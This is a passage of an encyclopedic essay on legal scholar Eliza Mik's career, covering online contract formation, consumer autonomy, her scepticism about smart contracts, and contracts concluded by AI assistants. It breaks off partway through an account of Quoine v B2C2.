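# Eliza Mik: a legal scholar's career from electronic contracts to artificial intelligence

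## Education, legal practice and early work on electronic contracts, to 2016

Eliza Mik is a legal scholar who works on contract law and information technology. In most of her writing, she considers whether contract law needs new rules when people start to make contracts through a new technology, and she usually concludes that it does not. But she has also argued that online businesses have gained a power over consumers that contract law does little to check.

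Mik studied law in Warsaw and Sydney and worked as an in-house lawyer for software and telecommunications companies. She taught at Singapore Management University (SMU) from January 2010 to December 2018 and at Melbourne Law School throughout 2019, then joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in January 2021. These dates come from her CV, CUHK's *Prof. Eliza Mik*, which lists no academic post for 2020. She began her research on blockchains, which are tamper-resistant records shared by many computers, while at SMU.

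### Education and legal practice

Mik's first law degree was a Master of Laws at the University of Warsaw, which her CV dates to 1994–1997. In 1994–1995 she also took a diploma in English and European law at the British Centre for English and European Legal Studies. Poland has a codified legal system, so the diploma is the earliest evidence in her record of training in the common law, the judge-made tradition of England, Australia and Singapore that most of her later work is based on. She completed a second Master of Laws in 2003 and a PhD in 2007, both at the University of Sydney. According to bepress' *About Eliza Mik*, a profile from her Singapore years, she held the Cooke, Cooke, Coghlan, Godfrey & Littlejohn Scholarship in 2003, 2004 and 2006.

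She practised law at software companies, internet start-ups and telecommunications providers in Poland, Malaysia and Australia, mainly advising on e-commerce and software licensing. She also spent two years advising a newly formed telecommunications company in the United Arab Emirates, where she drafted and negotiated agreements for the design, purchase and operation of its infrastructure. Her advice there also covered internet telephony, data protection, service providers' liability, and public key infrastructure, the system of certificates that lets a recipient check who signed a digital message. Neither profile gives the employers' names or the dates of the jobs, so it is unclear how her practice and her Sydney degrees overlapped. She returned to some of these subjects in her research, publishing an article in 2012 on mistaken identity and the difficulty of verifying from a distance who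 is on the other side of an online deal.

### How an online purchase becomes a contract

Contract formation is the process by which parties become legally bound, usually when one accepts the other's offer. Suppose a shop's website shows a kettle for £30. Under English law, which Singapore largely follows, the page is normally an "invitation to treat", meaning that the shop is inviting customers to make offers. The customer makes an offer by clicking "Place order", and the contract is formed when the shop accepts by emailing to confirm that it will supply the kettle. Each side must also give something in exchange, called consideration, which here is the kettle and the £30.

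Both parties must show contractual intention, an outward willingness to be legally bound. Under the objective theory of contract, judges look at what the parties said, wrote or did, not what they privately thought. If the customer believed that the button only saved the kettle to a wish list, but it plainly read "Place order", a reasonable seller would see an order and the contract stands. The theory protects a seller who relied on appearances, but not one who knew that the click was a mistake.

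Singapore's courts had to apply these ideas to the web early. Phang (2005), in *Contract Formation and Mistake in Cyberspace*, analysed the High Court's 2004 decision in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, which he thought was probably the first case anywhere on an internet mistake. He drew familiar issues from it: whether a web advertisement is an offer, how parties accept by email, and what happens when one side has made a mistake.

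### The thesis and the move to Singapore

Mik's doctoral thesis, *Contract formation in open electronic networks* (2007), is about the same process. The University of Sydney catalogued it under contracts, electronic commerce and the law of computer networks and the internet, without an abstract. The Chinese University of Hong Kong says it covers the private law side of e-commerce and general problems of transaction automation, which means using computer programs to make or perform contracts with little or no human action at the time. The second chapter is titled *The Technological Premises*, which suggests that she explained the networks before she turned to the law.

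After her thesis, she published a narrower article in 2009, *The Effectiveness of Acceptances Communicated by Electronic Means*, on whether the special rule for acceptances sent by post also applies to email. She observed that lawyers still had no settled answer to this basic question after nearly fifteen years of electronic commerce and many articles about it.

She joined SMU's law school in January 2010 as an assistant professor, teaching contract law and the law of e-commerce. The school gave her its "Top 20% Best Performing Teacher" award for the academic year 2010–2011. She also taught continuing education courses for practising lawyers, several of them on general contract law. In 2013 she gave one course on liquidated damages, the sums that parties fix in advance for a breach, and another on Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act. In 2015 she taught a course on legal problems in e-commerce.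 In 2016 she twice taught a course on the UK Supreme Court's reworking of the law on contractual penalties in *Cavendish v Makdessi*. Her courses in 2017 and 2018 covered blockchains and artificial intelligence.

### "The Unimportance of Being 'Electronic'"

Mik's fullest early statement of principle is *The Unimportance of Being "Electronic"* (2011), an article in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. She complained that writers on e-commerce kept adding "e-" or "cyber-" to ordinary legal concepts and treating the results as new kinds of law. She confined herself to what she called pure contract law and left out consumer protection and international conventions.

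Her argument starts with the internet's protocols, which engineers describe as a stack of five layers. The physical layer, at the bottom, carries signals. The data link, network and transport layers move data between machines, and the application layer, at the top, holds the services people use, such as email and the web. "Electronic" describes the signals in the physical layer. People's intentions aren't in those electrical impulses, just as the intention in a letter doesn't depend on whether it went by rail or by submarine. If "electronic" instead means that computers took part, it covers practically every communication at a distance except paper mail, and is too broad to be a useful category. The layer that matters to contract law is the application layer, where people write messages and press buttons.

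In her view, "internet contracting" fails for the opposite reason. The internet carries many methods of communication, which raise different problems. A spam filter can block an email without either party noticing, while a failure in instant messaging is usually apparent at once. A lawyer who reasons about "the internet" as a whole will miss such differences.

She then tested the claim on the question from her 2009 article of when an acceptance takes effect. Under the general "receipt rule", it takes effect when the other party receives it. The "postal acceptance rule" makes an exception for letters, which take effect as soon as the sender posts them. In *Entores v Miles Far East Corporation* (1955) and *Brinkibon v Stahag Stahl* (1983), English judges applied the receipt rule to telex, a network of linked teleprinters, and repeatedly described telex as instantaneous. Later writers concluded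 that the receipt rule must also govern email because email is fast too.

Mik thought this was a misreading. In *Brinkibon*, Lord Wilberforce had said that the answer depends on the parties' intentions, sound business practice and "a judgment where the risks should lie". Speed is also a poor test because judges and textbook writers speak of "almost" or "substantially" instantaneous messages without saying how much delay is too much, or whether to measure it up to when the message reaches the recipient's mail server or when it appears on the recipient's screen.

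Reliability looked more promising to her, since one justification for the postal rule is that letters nearly always arrive, and email is less dependable. Yet neither the postal rule nor a receipt rule works well when messages can go missing. If an emailed acceptance takes effect on sending and then disappears, the person who made the offer is bound without knowing it. If it takes effect only on receipt, the sender cannot safely start work until a confirmation comes back, and the postal rule exists to avoid that exchange of confirmations.

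So she proposed to start with how the parties were communicating, and to ask whether the exchange resembles a face-to-face conversation, in which information passes both ways in real time and each side notices at once if the other has not heard. A telephone call usually does, but a message on an answering machine does not, although the device is the same. Two people answering each other's emails within seconds come close. Where the resemblance is weak, a court should ask who chose the method and who chose to delay reading. This explains the outcomes of the old cases better, but a single rule for all internet messages would be more certain, as she partly conceded. Under her approach, a business that wants to know in advance when its emailed acceptance will bind a customer has to weigh a list of factors.

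The second half of the article is about clicks. A seller's standard terms become part of a contract if the customer signs them, even without reading them, or if the seller gives reasonable notice of them. Technically, a click only requests a file or triggers a response from a program, but Mik thought it could express agreement as well as a handshake can, because the law lets people show intention in any manner. She thought a click's meaning comes from its context. In her view, it mattered little whether a click also counts as a signature, except where a statute requires a signature, because a court would look at the same context either way.

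American courts had distinguished "click-wrap" agreements, in which the user must press "I agree", from "browse-wrap" agreements, in which the terms sit behind a link and the user carries on browsing. In the leading case, *Specht v Netscape* (2002), the court refused to enforce terms to which users had not clearly assented. Mik saw no basis in contract principles for demanding an extra click. Pressing "I agree" proves little if the page has not made clear what the user is agreeing to, and continued browsing can be acceptance if the user knows that terms apply. She thought the notice needed improving instead, but admitted that giving clear notice is harder online than on paper. The user's browser may rearrange the page or block the pop-up that holds the warning, and a visitor may reach an inner page without seeing the homepage.

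The article is less consistent about users who click without realising that they are entering into a contract. In one passage Mik held that such users should be bound unless they were coerced or misled about what a click does. She applied this even to users whom the site's designer had manipulated to some extent, because they took on the risks of the medium. A few pages later she insisted that the user must know that he is entering into a contract. Under the objective theory, the two statements are compatible only if "know" means "have reason to know", a distinction that matters a great deal on a site that looks like a free library.

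### The case for separate rules

Mik wrote the chapter *Formation online* (2010) for *Contract Formation*, an Oxford University Press treatise by Michael Furmston and Greg Tolhurst. A reviewer of the treatise thought it unfortunate that the subject needed its own chapter, since the general principles of offer and acceptance seemed flexible enough. The reviewer agreed with Mik on the substance, noting that she herself had written that future editions might not contain such a chapter, because she expected legal doctrine and case law to slowly absorb some of the issues. The third edition still had a separate chapter, *Contracts Formed Online and 'by' Computers* (2023), in which she pointed to the growth of online life since the pandemic and to technology that automates the whole of contract formation.

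Other scholars wanted more change. In *Contract in a networked world*, Brownsword (2010) argued that contract doctrine needed reform as businesses formed networks of connected contracts and consumer markets moved online. He was concerned with how the parties now deal with one another, so arguing that "electronic" is an empty word does not address his concern.

Governments had a different reason for acting. Differences between national laws had come to look like a barrier to electronic trade (Chong and Chao, 2006). In 2001, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) asked a working group to draft common rules, which became the 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. Ter (2006) argued in *Towards Uniform Electronic Contracting Law* that legal uncertainty is expensive for business, and that uniform rules make outcomes more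 predictable and transactions cheaper.

Singapore joined the convention in July 2010, the first Asian country to do so, and re-enacted its Electronic Transactions Act to match. IMDA, the country's communications regulator, explained in *Differences between ETA 1998 and ETA 2010* that the old provisions on when a message counts as sent or received dated from the time of closed computer systems and did not suit email that passes between servers. The new Act also confirmed that a website advertising prices to the world is inviting offers, unless the seller clearly indicates an intention to be bound.

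Mik had already opposed a similar plan in Australia. In *Updating the Electronic Transactions Act?* (2010) she predicted that it would create a parallel regime for contracts made electronically and increase uncertainty in online commerce, which the legislation was meant to reduce. In *Certainty at last?* (2013) she turned to the Singapore Act, whose definition of "electronic" is so wide that it covers nearly everything, including faxes, except face-to-face dealings and paper letters. The Act's new rules also overlap and interfere with the old ones, so a lawyer must work out which set governs each step of a single deal.

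Her criticism is strongest where the Act restates or overlaps with the common law. The provision on web advertisements adds little to what a Singapore lawyer already knows, and the provisions on sending and receipt define when each occurs without settling which of them completes a contract. But the convention's supporters were thinking of traders who deal with buyers in other countries and may not know the common law. A written rule is useful to those traders even if it repeats the common law. Mik's 2011 article, which set conventions aside, does not address this point.

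### Consumers' choices and the limits of contract law

In 2016 she turned to consumers, whom the earlier article had also left out. *The Erosion of Autonomy in Online Consumer Transactions* (Mik, 2016) examined what happens before the consumer clicks. By autonomy she meant, roughly, the ability to choose with an awareness of the options. Since nobody chooses free of all influence, she borrowed the regulation scholar Robert Baldwin's test of whether the person can recognise and manage the influence.

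In Mik's account, the damage comes from the combination of technologies rather than any single one, as the example of the kettle buyer shows. The buyer uses a search engine, which ranks the shops and mixes paid links with ordinary results. A shop with money to spend stores copies of its site close to its customers so that its page loads sooner, because shoppers abandon slow pages. The shop may have tested its colours and layout on earlier visitors to find the version that sold most. It may also use data about past behaviour to show this buyer more expensive models first, or a different price. Other kettles remain available, but the buyer is unlikely to come across them.

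She added that the seller may now know things about the buyer that the buyer does not. A shop assistant can see that a customer is in tears, but an online business can infer from data that someone is grieving or prone to compulsive shopping, and can time its offers accordingly. She objected to the business finding and profiting from the weakness, even though it had not caused it.

Mik described these influences in stronger terms than her evidence supported, at one point calling the web "a giant opaque vending machine". Her public examples included Facebook's experiment on its users' moods and Google's trial of forty shades of blue for its links. These show that companies test influence on a large scale, but not how much it changes what people buy. She acknowledged that most of the research was proprietary, that people disputed whether targeted advertising had an advantage over ordinary advertising,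 and that many techniques might not yet be powerful enough to manipulate choices directly.

She next went through the doctrines that let a party escape a contract which looks valid from the outside.

| Doctrine | What the consumer would have to show | Why Mik thought it seldom fits |
|---|---|---|
| Duress | An illegitimate threat | A friendly interface contains no threat |
| Misrepresentation | A false statement of fact that led to the contract | A business can make alternatives hard to find without stating anything false |
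| Unilateral mistake | A mistake about the terms of the contract | A belief that one has seen the best deal does not concern the terms |
| Undue influence | Actual pressure, or a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation | Shops and customers rarely have such a relationship, and choosing one product over another needs no explanation |
| Unconscionable dealing | An oppressive bargain and deliberate exploitation of certain kinds of weakness | English courts apply it narrowly, though Australian courts are less strict |

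The common difficulty is that the bargain may be reasonable. The kettle works and £30 is a fair price. The buyer objects to never having seen the other options, and contract law barely addresses that.

This qualifies her earlier confidence and in places reverses her manner of arguing. In 2011 she wanted lawyers to erase the mental division between online and offline, and she used trains and postmen to make the technology look ordinary. In 2016 she called the web a discrete transacting environment and warned that eager comparisons with shops and malls hide what is different about it, because a mall does not rearrange itself according to each visitor's mood. She had also argued in 2011 that users had to bear the risks of the medium, but by 2016 she thought they could not reasonably be expected to see those risks.

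She did not, however, conclude that contract law should change. She still accepted that these contracts are valid on their face and thought it pointless to stretch doctrines case by case when a practice affects nearly every online consumer. In another chapter of the same year, *Problems of intention and consideration in online transactions* (2016), she maintained that traditional principles apply and that the question is how they apply. But she no longer thought those principles were enough to protect consumers.

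She wanted regulators to impose prohibitions rather than require more disclosure, which would only add to the text that people already ignore. Her preferred starting point was the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which bans conduct likely to distort consumers' decisions, whether or not anyone proves a loss. She argued that the directive is weak because it judges such conduct against an "average consumer" who is well informed, observant and rational, while businesses design their sites around evidence that real consumers are none of these things. She proposed redefining that consumer and recognising that anyone can be temporarily vulnerable. She thought stricter privacy law would help more, by cutting off the data, but was improbable. Meanwhile, consumers in the EU could at least use their right to withdraw from an online purchase within fourteen days without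 giving a reason.

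## Research on smart contracts, 2014 to 2024

Mik began to research smart contracts and blockchains in 2014, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the first article on them in her CV dates from 2017. Enthusiasts were then claiming that the technology would make banks, lawyers and courts unnecessary. Mik asked what the technology does and whether that matters to contract law, much as she had in 2011 about "internet contracting", but this time she also doubted that the technology worked as advertised.

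### A smart contract for crop insurance

A farmer might buy drought insurance that pays $1,000 if the national weather service records less than 50 millimetres of rain over the summer. Such a policy is called parametric because the payout depends on a measurement, so nobody has to inspect the crop. The insurer's staff would ordinarily look up the rainfall and send the money, but with a smart contract a program does both.

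The program runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers group new transactions into blocks and link each block mathematically to the one before, so changing an old entry requires redoing that block and all later ones. Bitcoin's blockchain, built for payments, supports only simple conditions, such as requiring two people's digital keys before money moves. Ethereum's developers built its blockchain for smart contracts, and it can run much more complex programs for a fee that rises with the amount of computation.

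Once a programmer has put the insurance program on Ethereum, the insurer deposits $1,000 in cryptocurrency with it and the farmer pays the premium. At the end of the summer, the program compares the rainfall with 50 millimetres. It then sends the deposit either to the farmer or back to the insurer, and nobody at the insurer can delay or refuse the claim.

But the program has no direct access to the weather. An outside service, called an oracle, has to supply the rainfall figure, normally by copying it from another source, here the weather service. Suppose 40 millimetres fell, but the oracle reports 60 because a gauge was faulty or someone bribed the operator. The insurer gets its deposit back and the farmer gets nothing. If no report arrives, the program cannot settle the claim. De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, who also use the crop insurance example in *Smart contracts*, point out that the parties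 cannot recover an invalid payment through the blockchain unless the code already provides for it. The farmer could still sue, but smart contracts were supposed to make lawsuits unnecessary.

### Terminology and the limits of code

Mik (2017), in *Smart contracts: Terminology, technical limitations and real world complexity*, blamed much of the confusion about smart contracts on the name. Some writers use it for any program that moves digital assets on a blockchain under preset rules. Others mean a legal agreement that is written in code or carried out by it. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, wanted to build contractual terms into hardware and software so that nobody could break them. A weather app may be a smart contract in the programmers' sense, but unlike crop insurance, it involves no exchange and therefore no consideration. In most cases that do involve an exchange, Mik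 thought, there would be an ordinary agreement behind the code, and the program would only help to perform it.

Technical writers often called the vending machine an early smart contract. Mik replied that the vendor uses the machine to make an offer to the public, and a contract arises when a customer puts in the money. The machine can release a drink, but its mechanism cannot embody a warranty that the drink is fit for its purpose.

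She objected to "validation" and "self-enforcement" for similar reasons. When the computers on a blockchain validate a payment, they confirm that the sender had the tokens and met the technical conditions for sending them. They do not check whether the money was owed or whether someone agreed under duress. "Self-enforcing" code performs an obligation, whereas courts enforce contracts after something has gone wrong, usually by awarding damages.

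Mik saw few legal obstacles to smart contracts. Contract law rarely demands a particular form, so parties can express their agreement in code, and a court will ask the usual questions about intention and consideration. If one party misled the other, a court may set the agreement aside even after the program has run.

Her larger doubts were about how much of a contract can be expressed in code. A crop insurance term such as "Pay $1,000 if rainfall is below 50 millimetres" is easy to code, but somebody must first decide that "drought" means that figure, at a particular weather station, over particular months. Courts usually interpret contracts after a dispute, considering the context and commercial common sense. With a smart contract, somebody has to interpret the terms in advance, perhaps a programmer with no legal training. If the policy also requires the farmer to take reasonable care of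 the crop, no list of instructions can cover everything that reasonable care might involve. Lawyers often leave such terms vague on purpose, so that the parties can adapt. Replacing them with a precise rule for every eventuality produces longer programs, which contain more errors.

Mik also thought in 2017 that computers could not reliably turn legal prose into code. That objection is dated, since AI systems now routinely write programs from plain-language instructions, but someone still has to decide what the words of the contract mean. She returned to the subject in *Contracts in Code?* (2021), which she later cited for the point that a perfect translation is impossible because natural languages are expressive but imprecise, while programming languages gain their precision by permitting far less. In *Languages for Smart and Computable Contracts* (2021), Clack also asked how anyone could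 be confident that code matches the parties' intentions. As a computer scientist, he focused more on designing better languages.

Mik considered crop insurance one of the easier cases because rainfall is public information, but she noted that sensors can report different temperatures for the same place, so the parties must agree beforehand which reading to use. It is much harder to verify automatically that a delivered box contains grade A apples or a genuine designer handbag.

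Automatic execution does not guarantee performance either. A coding error might send the farmer $100 instead of $1,000. Since neither party caused this, Mik preferred to call it a malfunction rather than a breach, and she thought the parties might need to agree in advance who bears the loss. The code may also run without error but do something the parties never agreed to. If a law passed in the middle of the summer forbids such payments, a program that cannot be stopped will still make them.

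The parties lose some choices too. An insurer might overlook a late premium to keep a good customer, but it cannot do so if the program cancels the policy automatically. Mik added that the law generally lets a party break a contract and pay compensation when that is cheaper than performing, but unstoppable code removes this option.

These objections are weaker if the parties can still stop the program. Lim, Saw and Sargeant had already proposed such an arrangement in their 2016 paper *Smart Contracts: Bridging the Gap Between Expectation and Reality*. Under their model, an ordinary written contract prevails over the code, the code performs only fixed obligations such as paying a sum on a set date, and a fail-safe lets the parties terminate or amend the code. This is compatible with Mik's conclusion that smart contracts suit a rather narrow range of transactions. She mainly argued against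 the claim, common in white papers and blogs, that code could replace contracts and courts altogether.

### Work with Kelvin Low and the year in Melbourne

In March 2017 Mik taught a course on blockchains for practising lawyers with her SMU colleague Kelvin Low and a researcher from IBM. She and Low presented a joint paper at an SMU workshop in February 2018. She later left SMU for Melbourne Law School, but in November 2019 she was an external research fellow at SMU. That year she published *Smart Contracts: A Requiem* in the *Journal of Contract Law*, and her paper with Low came out as *Pause the Blockchain Legal Revolution*.

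Mik's joint paper with Low extended her doubts from contracts to property, since some enthusiasts wanted to keep land registers on blockchains. In her summary of the paper, Mik explains that a blockchain cannot establish whether the rightful owner or a fraudster registered a house, and that a court cannot easily have a mistake corrected when no one is in charge of the record. Copies of the record may also split permanently into rival versions, and by then bitcoin already had at least five. After a split, people may own two kinds of coin, but both versions of a land register would refer to the same house. These arguments apply to blockchains that anyone can join. Mik and Low warned against applying them to systems with restricted membership, so most of them would not apply to a register that a land office controlled.

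### Whom the users still have to trust

By the time of *Smart Contracts: Tales of Trust and Certainty* (2022), Mik was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In 2017 she had taken Bitcoin as her main example and accepted that its blockchain was "trustless", meaning that users can establish who holds which coins without relying on any one person or institution. In 2022 she concentrated on Ethereum and left aside whether smart contracts are contracts in law. She explained that programs do not become trustless by running on a blockchain, because the network executes them as written and cannot check whether they contain errors or match what the parties agreed.

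The farmer therefore has to trust the programmer, who may be anonymous, inexperienced or dishonest. Mik imagined a program whose description promises a fixed monthly payment from one account to another, while its code also sends 0.1% of each payment to a third account. Most users cannot read the code, although enthusiasts answered that anyone could inspect it, and programmers often publish only the version meant for machines. Hiring an auditor brings back the human intermediary that the technology was supposed to remove. Mik returned to this theme in a 2024 editorial, *Smart Contracts and the Myth of Transparency*.

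Even an expert cannot test how a program will behave with every other program on the network, some of which are malicious. In 2016 an attacker exploited this weakness in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. The attacker's program repeatedly requested a withdrawal before the fund's program had updated its records, and drained more than $60 million. De Filippi and colleagues recount that the Ethereum community responded by changing the blockchain itself. People could therefore override supposedly unalterable code if enough of them agreed, which supports Mik's view that users still depend on people.

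She also saw a dilemma in the promise that nobody can alter a smart contract. Mistakes in the insurance program would be permanent unless somebody could correct them, and the farmer would then have to trust that person.

In 2017 Mik mentioned that parties could use several oracles and require a set number to agree. In her 2022 article, she examined networks whose operators deposit cryptocurrency and forfeit it if they report falsely. The deposits discourage bribery only while they are worth more than the money the smart contract controls. Agreement among the operators also shows only what most of them reported, and they could all be wrong if, for example, they relied on the same broken rain gauge.

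Code leaves legal questions open too. If the description of the farmer's policy gives 50 millimetres and the code uses 40, someone has to decide which prevails. If the programmer is anonymous and no company runs the network, it may be unclear whom the farmer can sue. Mik contrasted this with ordinary financial services, where firms test their software rigorously, rules allocate losses, and customers have an identifiable business to sue.

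Mik concluded that smart contracts are technically incapable of increasing certainty or removing the need to trust people. Her evidence supports the point about trust better than the point about certainty. A farmer whose insurance is a smart contract has to trust a programmer, an oracle and a weather service instead of the insurer's claims department, but the weather service gains nothing if the claim is refused, which could make payment more likely. Mik listed what can go wrong with the new arrangement but did not compare it with the old one.

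### The case for smart contracts

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, was more hopeful, writing in its 2021 advice that smart contracts "are expected to revolutionise the way we do business". A 2021 Oxford Law Blogs post about the advice distinguishes between agreements in ordinary language that code performs, agreements written entirely in code, and mixtures of the two. Agreements written entirely in code raise the most difficult questions about formation and interpretation. For example, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, it may be hard to establish that people have made a contract if they dealt with each other only through a blockchain.

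The Commission nevertheless found that existing principles could accommodate smart contracts, and another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, quotes the Commission's view that English law needed no statutory reform. Mik had reached much the same legal conclusion in 2017, though she had a far lower opinion of the technology.

Academic supporters of smart contracts largely agree with Mik about the law. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, described smart contracts as a form of self-help, in which a party secures performance in advance instead of going to court. He thought courts and legislatures should not discourage this, though they might have to police unconscionable cases. DiMatteo and Poncibò (2019) found that contract law still applies and that litigation remains likely, so they recommended building remedies into the code. Vessio, Beckmann and colleagues (2024), in *InPerpetuity{Challenging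 Misperceptions of the Term 'Smart Contract'}*, also think contract law needs no major change. They reject the Commission's term "smart legal contract" because a contract is legally binding by definition.

Arizona changed its electronic transactions statute in 2017 to accommodate smart contracts, and seven other US states copied it. Reyes argued in *Emerging Technology's Language Wars* that the wording prevents the statute from accommodating smart contracts at all. Mik had made a similar complaint about Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act.

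Bushansky (2026) offers a more ambitious defence in *Smart Contracts: Doctrinal Restoration and a Synthesized Theory of Contract Law*, comparing smart contracts to barter. If both sides hand over their property at the same moment, neither can take the other's and then default. This answers Mik well when people swap two digital assets, because both are on the blockchain and the program needs no oracle. The argument does not help the farmer, who pays in the spring for protection that depends on the summer's rain. Vatiero (2024) is closer to Mik on such longer relationships, arguing in *The "Dark Side" of Smart Contracts* that smart contracts can raise transaction costs when the parties need to adapt.

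### Commercial use

Smart contracts are most clearly useful in decentralised finance, where programs handle lending and trading in cryptocurrencies without a bank. Mik accepted in 2022 that they were indispensable there. This is hard to reconcile with the summary of her earlier paper with Low, which called the promised legal revolution a damp squib. That forecast has held up well for English contract law but was less accurate about the software.

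Outside cryptocurrency, Mishcon de Reya lists parametric insurance, aviation refuelling and the monitoring of real estate service agreements as uses for smart contracts. Vessio and colleagues were working on a supply chain for hydrogen vehicles, which had some parts coded on a blockchain and which they eventually aimed to automate fully. Most of these uses depend on something a device can measure, as one would expect from Mik's 2017 analysis.

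It is harder to judge whether use has remained as narrow as Mik expected. Vessio and colleagues describe growing adoption and cite a forecast that the world market for smart contracts will rise from $2.14 billion in 2024 to $12.55 billion by 2032. But the forecast does not show how many commercial agreements rely on them, or for which obligations. Bushansky, writing in 2026, still describes their effect on markets as largely potential. Mik's prediction therefore remains plausible for 2025 and 2026 but unconfirmed.

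The European Union's financial markets regulator published a working paper on Ethereum's smart contracts in 2024. The paper acknowledged their potential for financial innovation but also noted risks to investors and financial stability (Huang and Pettigrove, 2024, *Just how smart?*).

Mik also predicted in 2017 that smart contracts would not reduce the need for lawyers and courts, and this prediction has more support. In *Reverse Engineering Smart Contracts* (2025), she pointed to recent regulations, enforcement actions and court orders that she thought revealed deep confusion about the technology and basic legal concepts. She also complained that there was still little agreement on what a smart contract is.

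## The move to Hong Kong and research on contracts made by AI systems

Mik joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Faculty of Law as an assistant professor in January 2021. She taught contract law and legal technologies, and in March 2023 she was the only person listed under "Legal Technology" in the university's list of academic staff.

Outside the university, she had advised the World Bank and Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and she belonged to an expert group on the digital economy at UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law body whose 2005 convention she had criticised. She was also a research associate at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Society and Technology in the Netherlands and an affiliate of the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. The Chinese University of Hong Kong gives no dates for these roles. She spoke at Tilburg in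 September 2018 and February 2019, and she spoke about AI and contracts at UNCITRAL's judicial summits in Hong Kong in November 2021 and November 2023.

Mik began working on contracts made by AI systems before she moved to Hong Kong. In July 2018 she gave a talk at Singapore's intellectual property office called "From Vending Machines to Electronic Agents", and much of her later reasoning also starts with vending machines and moves on to electronic agents.

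### Contracts that nobody knew about

Suppose a customer tells an AI assistant to replace a broken kettle for no more than £40. While the customer and the shopkeeper are asleep, the assistant orders one for £30 and the shop's software confirms the sale. Neither person knows that a contract exists, which kettle it is for or what it costs, yet a contract requires an agreement and an intention to be bound.

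Courts had already dealt with simpler cases. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning analysed an automatic ticket machine much as Mik later analysed the vending machine. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued using the insurers' criteria, even while they were unaware of the policies, because they had invited brokers to use the software. The Singapore Court of Appeal discussed both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where it had to decide whether two trading programs had made a contract.

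### Mik's answer

Mik indicated her view in the subtitle of *From Automation to Autonomy* (2020), "Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law". She set out the paper's starting points in a seminar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. As in 2011, they were that people can show intention in any manner and that the law judges it objectively. On that reasoning, a customer who gives an assistant a payment card and an instruction to buy has shown the shop an intention to be bound, even without knowing about the particular order.

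In *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Mik (2022) added the practical reason that nobody could safely rely on statements on a screen if people could disown them because a mindless computer process had produced them. She argued that the common law of contract is technology neutral and generally disregards how a party's statement came about.

In the seminar she also asked whether automating a mental task differs from automating a physical one. A vending machine releases a drink at a price its owner chose, while a trading algorithm may choose the price. She answered that computers' greater speed, and their ability to weigh more factors than a human trader, are no reason to abandon established principles. This answer deals well with differences of degree, but less well with the case of a program that agrees to a price its owner would have refused.

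Mik (2025) stated her position most bluntly in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*: "what matters is the output of the computation - not the computation itself". She complained that every couple of years legal scholars revive the theory that contracts made by programs are invalid because programs have no mental states. She was just as critical of scholars who try to defend the validity of these contracts by crediting programs with an "artificial" intention. In her view, both groups misunderstand the role of mental states in making a contract and overlook long-standing commercial practice.

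She had been more cautious in a 2020 chapter, *The Resilience of Contract Law in Light of Technological Change*. Although she did not doubt that the objective theory still applied, she accepted that algorithmic trading and autonomous agents may affect whether intention exists, and that new technologies make the theory difficult to rely on. She leaves this concession out of her later summaries.

### Legal personality

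Some scholars would go further and give AI systems legal personality, which would let them hold rights and duties in their own name. The assistant could then be the customer's agent in the full legal sense, like an employee who buys supplies for a company, or even the buyer itself. Mik took up the subject in "AI as a Legal Entity", a chapter in a 2021 Oxford University Press book on AI and intellectual property. She had presented it in Singapore in November 2019, with a question mark in the title.

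In her 2025 chapter, Mik treats legal personhood for AI systems as the extreme version of the "artificial intention" theories that she rejects. If an order placed by an AI assistant already counts as the customer's own statement, contract law doesn't need a new legal person. The shop would also gain little from one, since it could hardly recover the price of the order from a program that owned nothing.

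Linarelli (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation*, asked what an AI system would need before it could take part in a contract as humans do. He listed six conditions:

- It must be able to act with intention, and the intention must cause the action.
- Humans must be in a position to recognise and respect that intention.
- It must be able to share a goal with others and plan with them to achieve it.
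- It must recognise the authority of law and legal obligation.
- It must accept that a contract is a binding commitment to someone else.
- It must be able to do all this together with humans.

Linarelli thought that ChatGPT and similar systems were "talkers not doers". AI assistants now place orders for their users, so that description is out of date, but placing an order does not show that a system understands it as a commitment. His conditions conflict with Mik's view less than they seem to, because he asked when a machine could be a contracting party in a philosophical or psychological sense, while she asked when a machine's output binds the person using it. An assistant could meet none of his six conditions and still bind its user to a purchase.

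### *Quoine v B2C2*

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also traded there as a market-maker, placing standing orders so that other users had someone to trade with, and did about 98% of the exchange's market-making. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from elsewhere. The program stopped placing new orders, and the existing ones gradually ran out. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

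That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had too few market prices to work from. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the program, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it could keep running. The programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

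Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. It argued that the two customers believed they were buying at close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party makes a mistake about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also acted unconscionably.

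The Singapore Court of Appeal readily found that contracts existed, although no human knew of them or their terms at the time. Deciding whose knowledge of the mistake counted was harder. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

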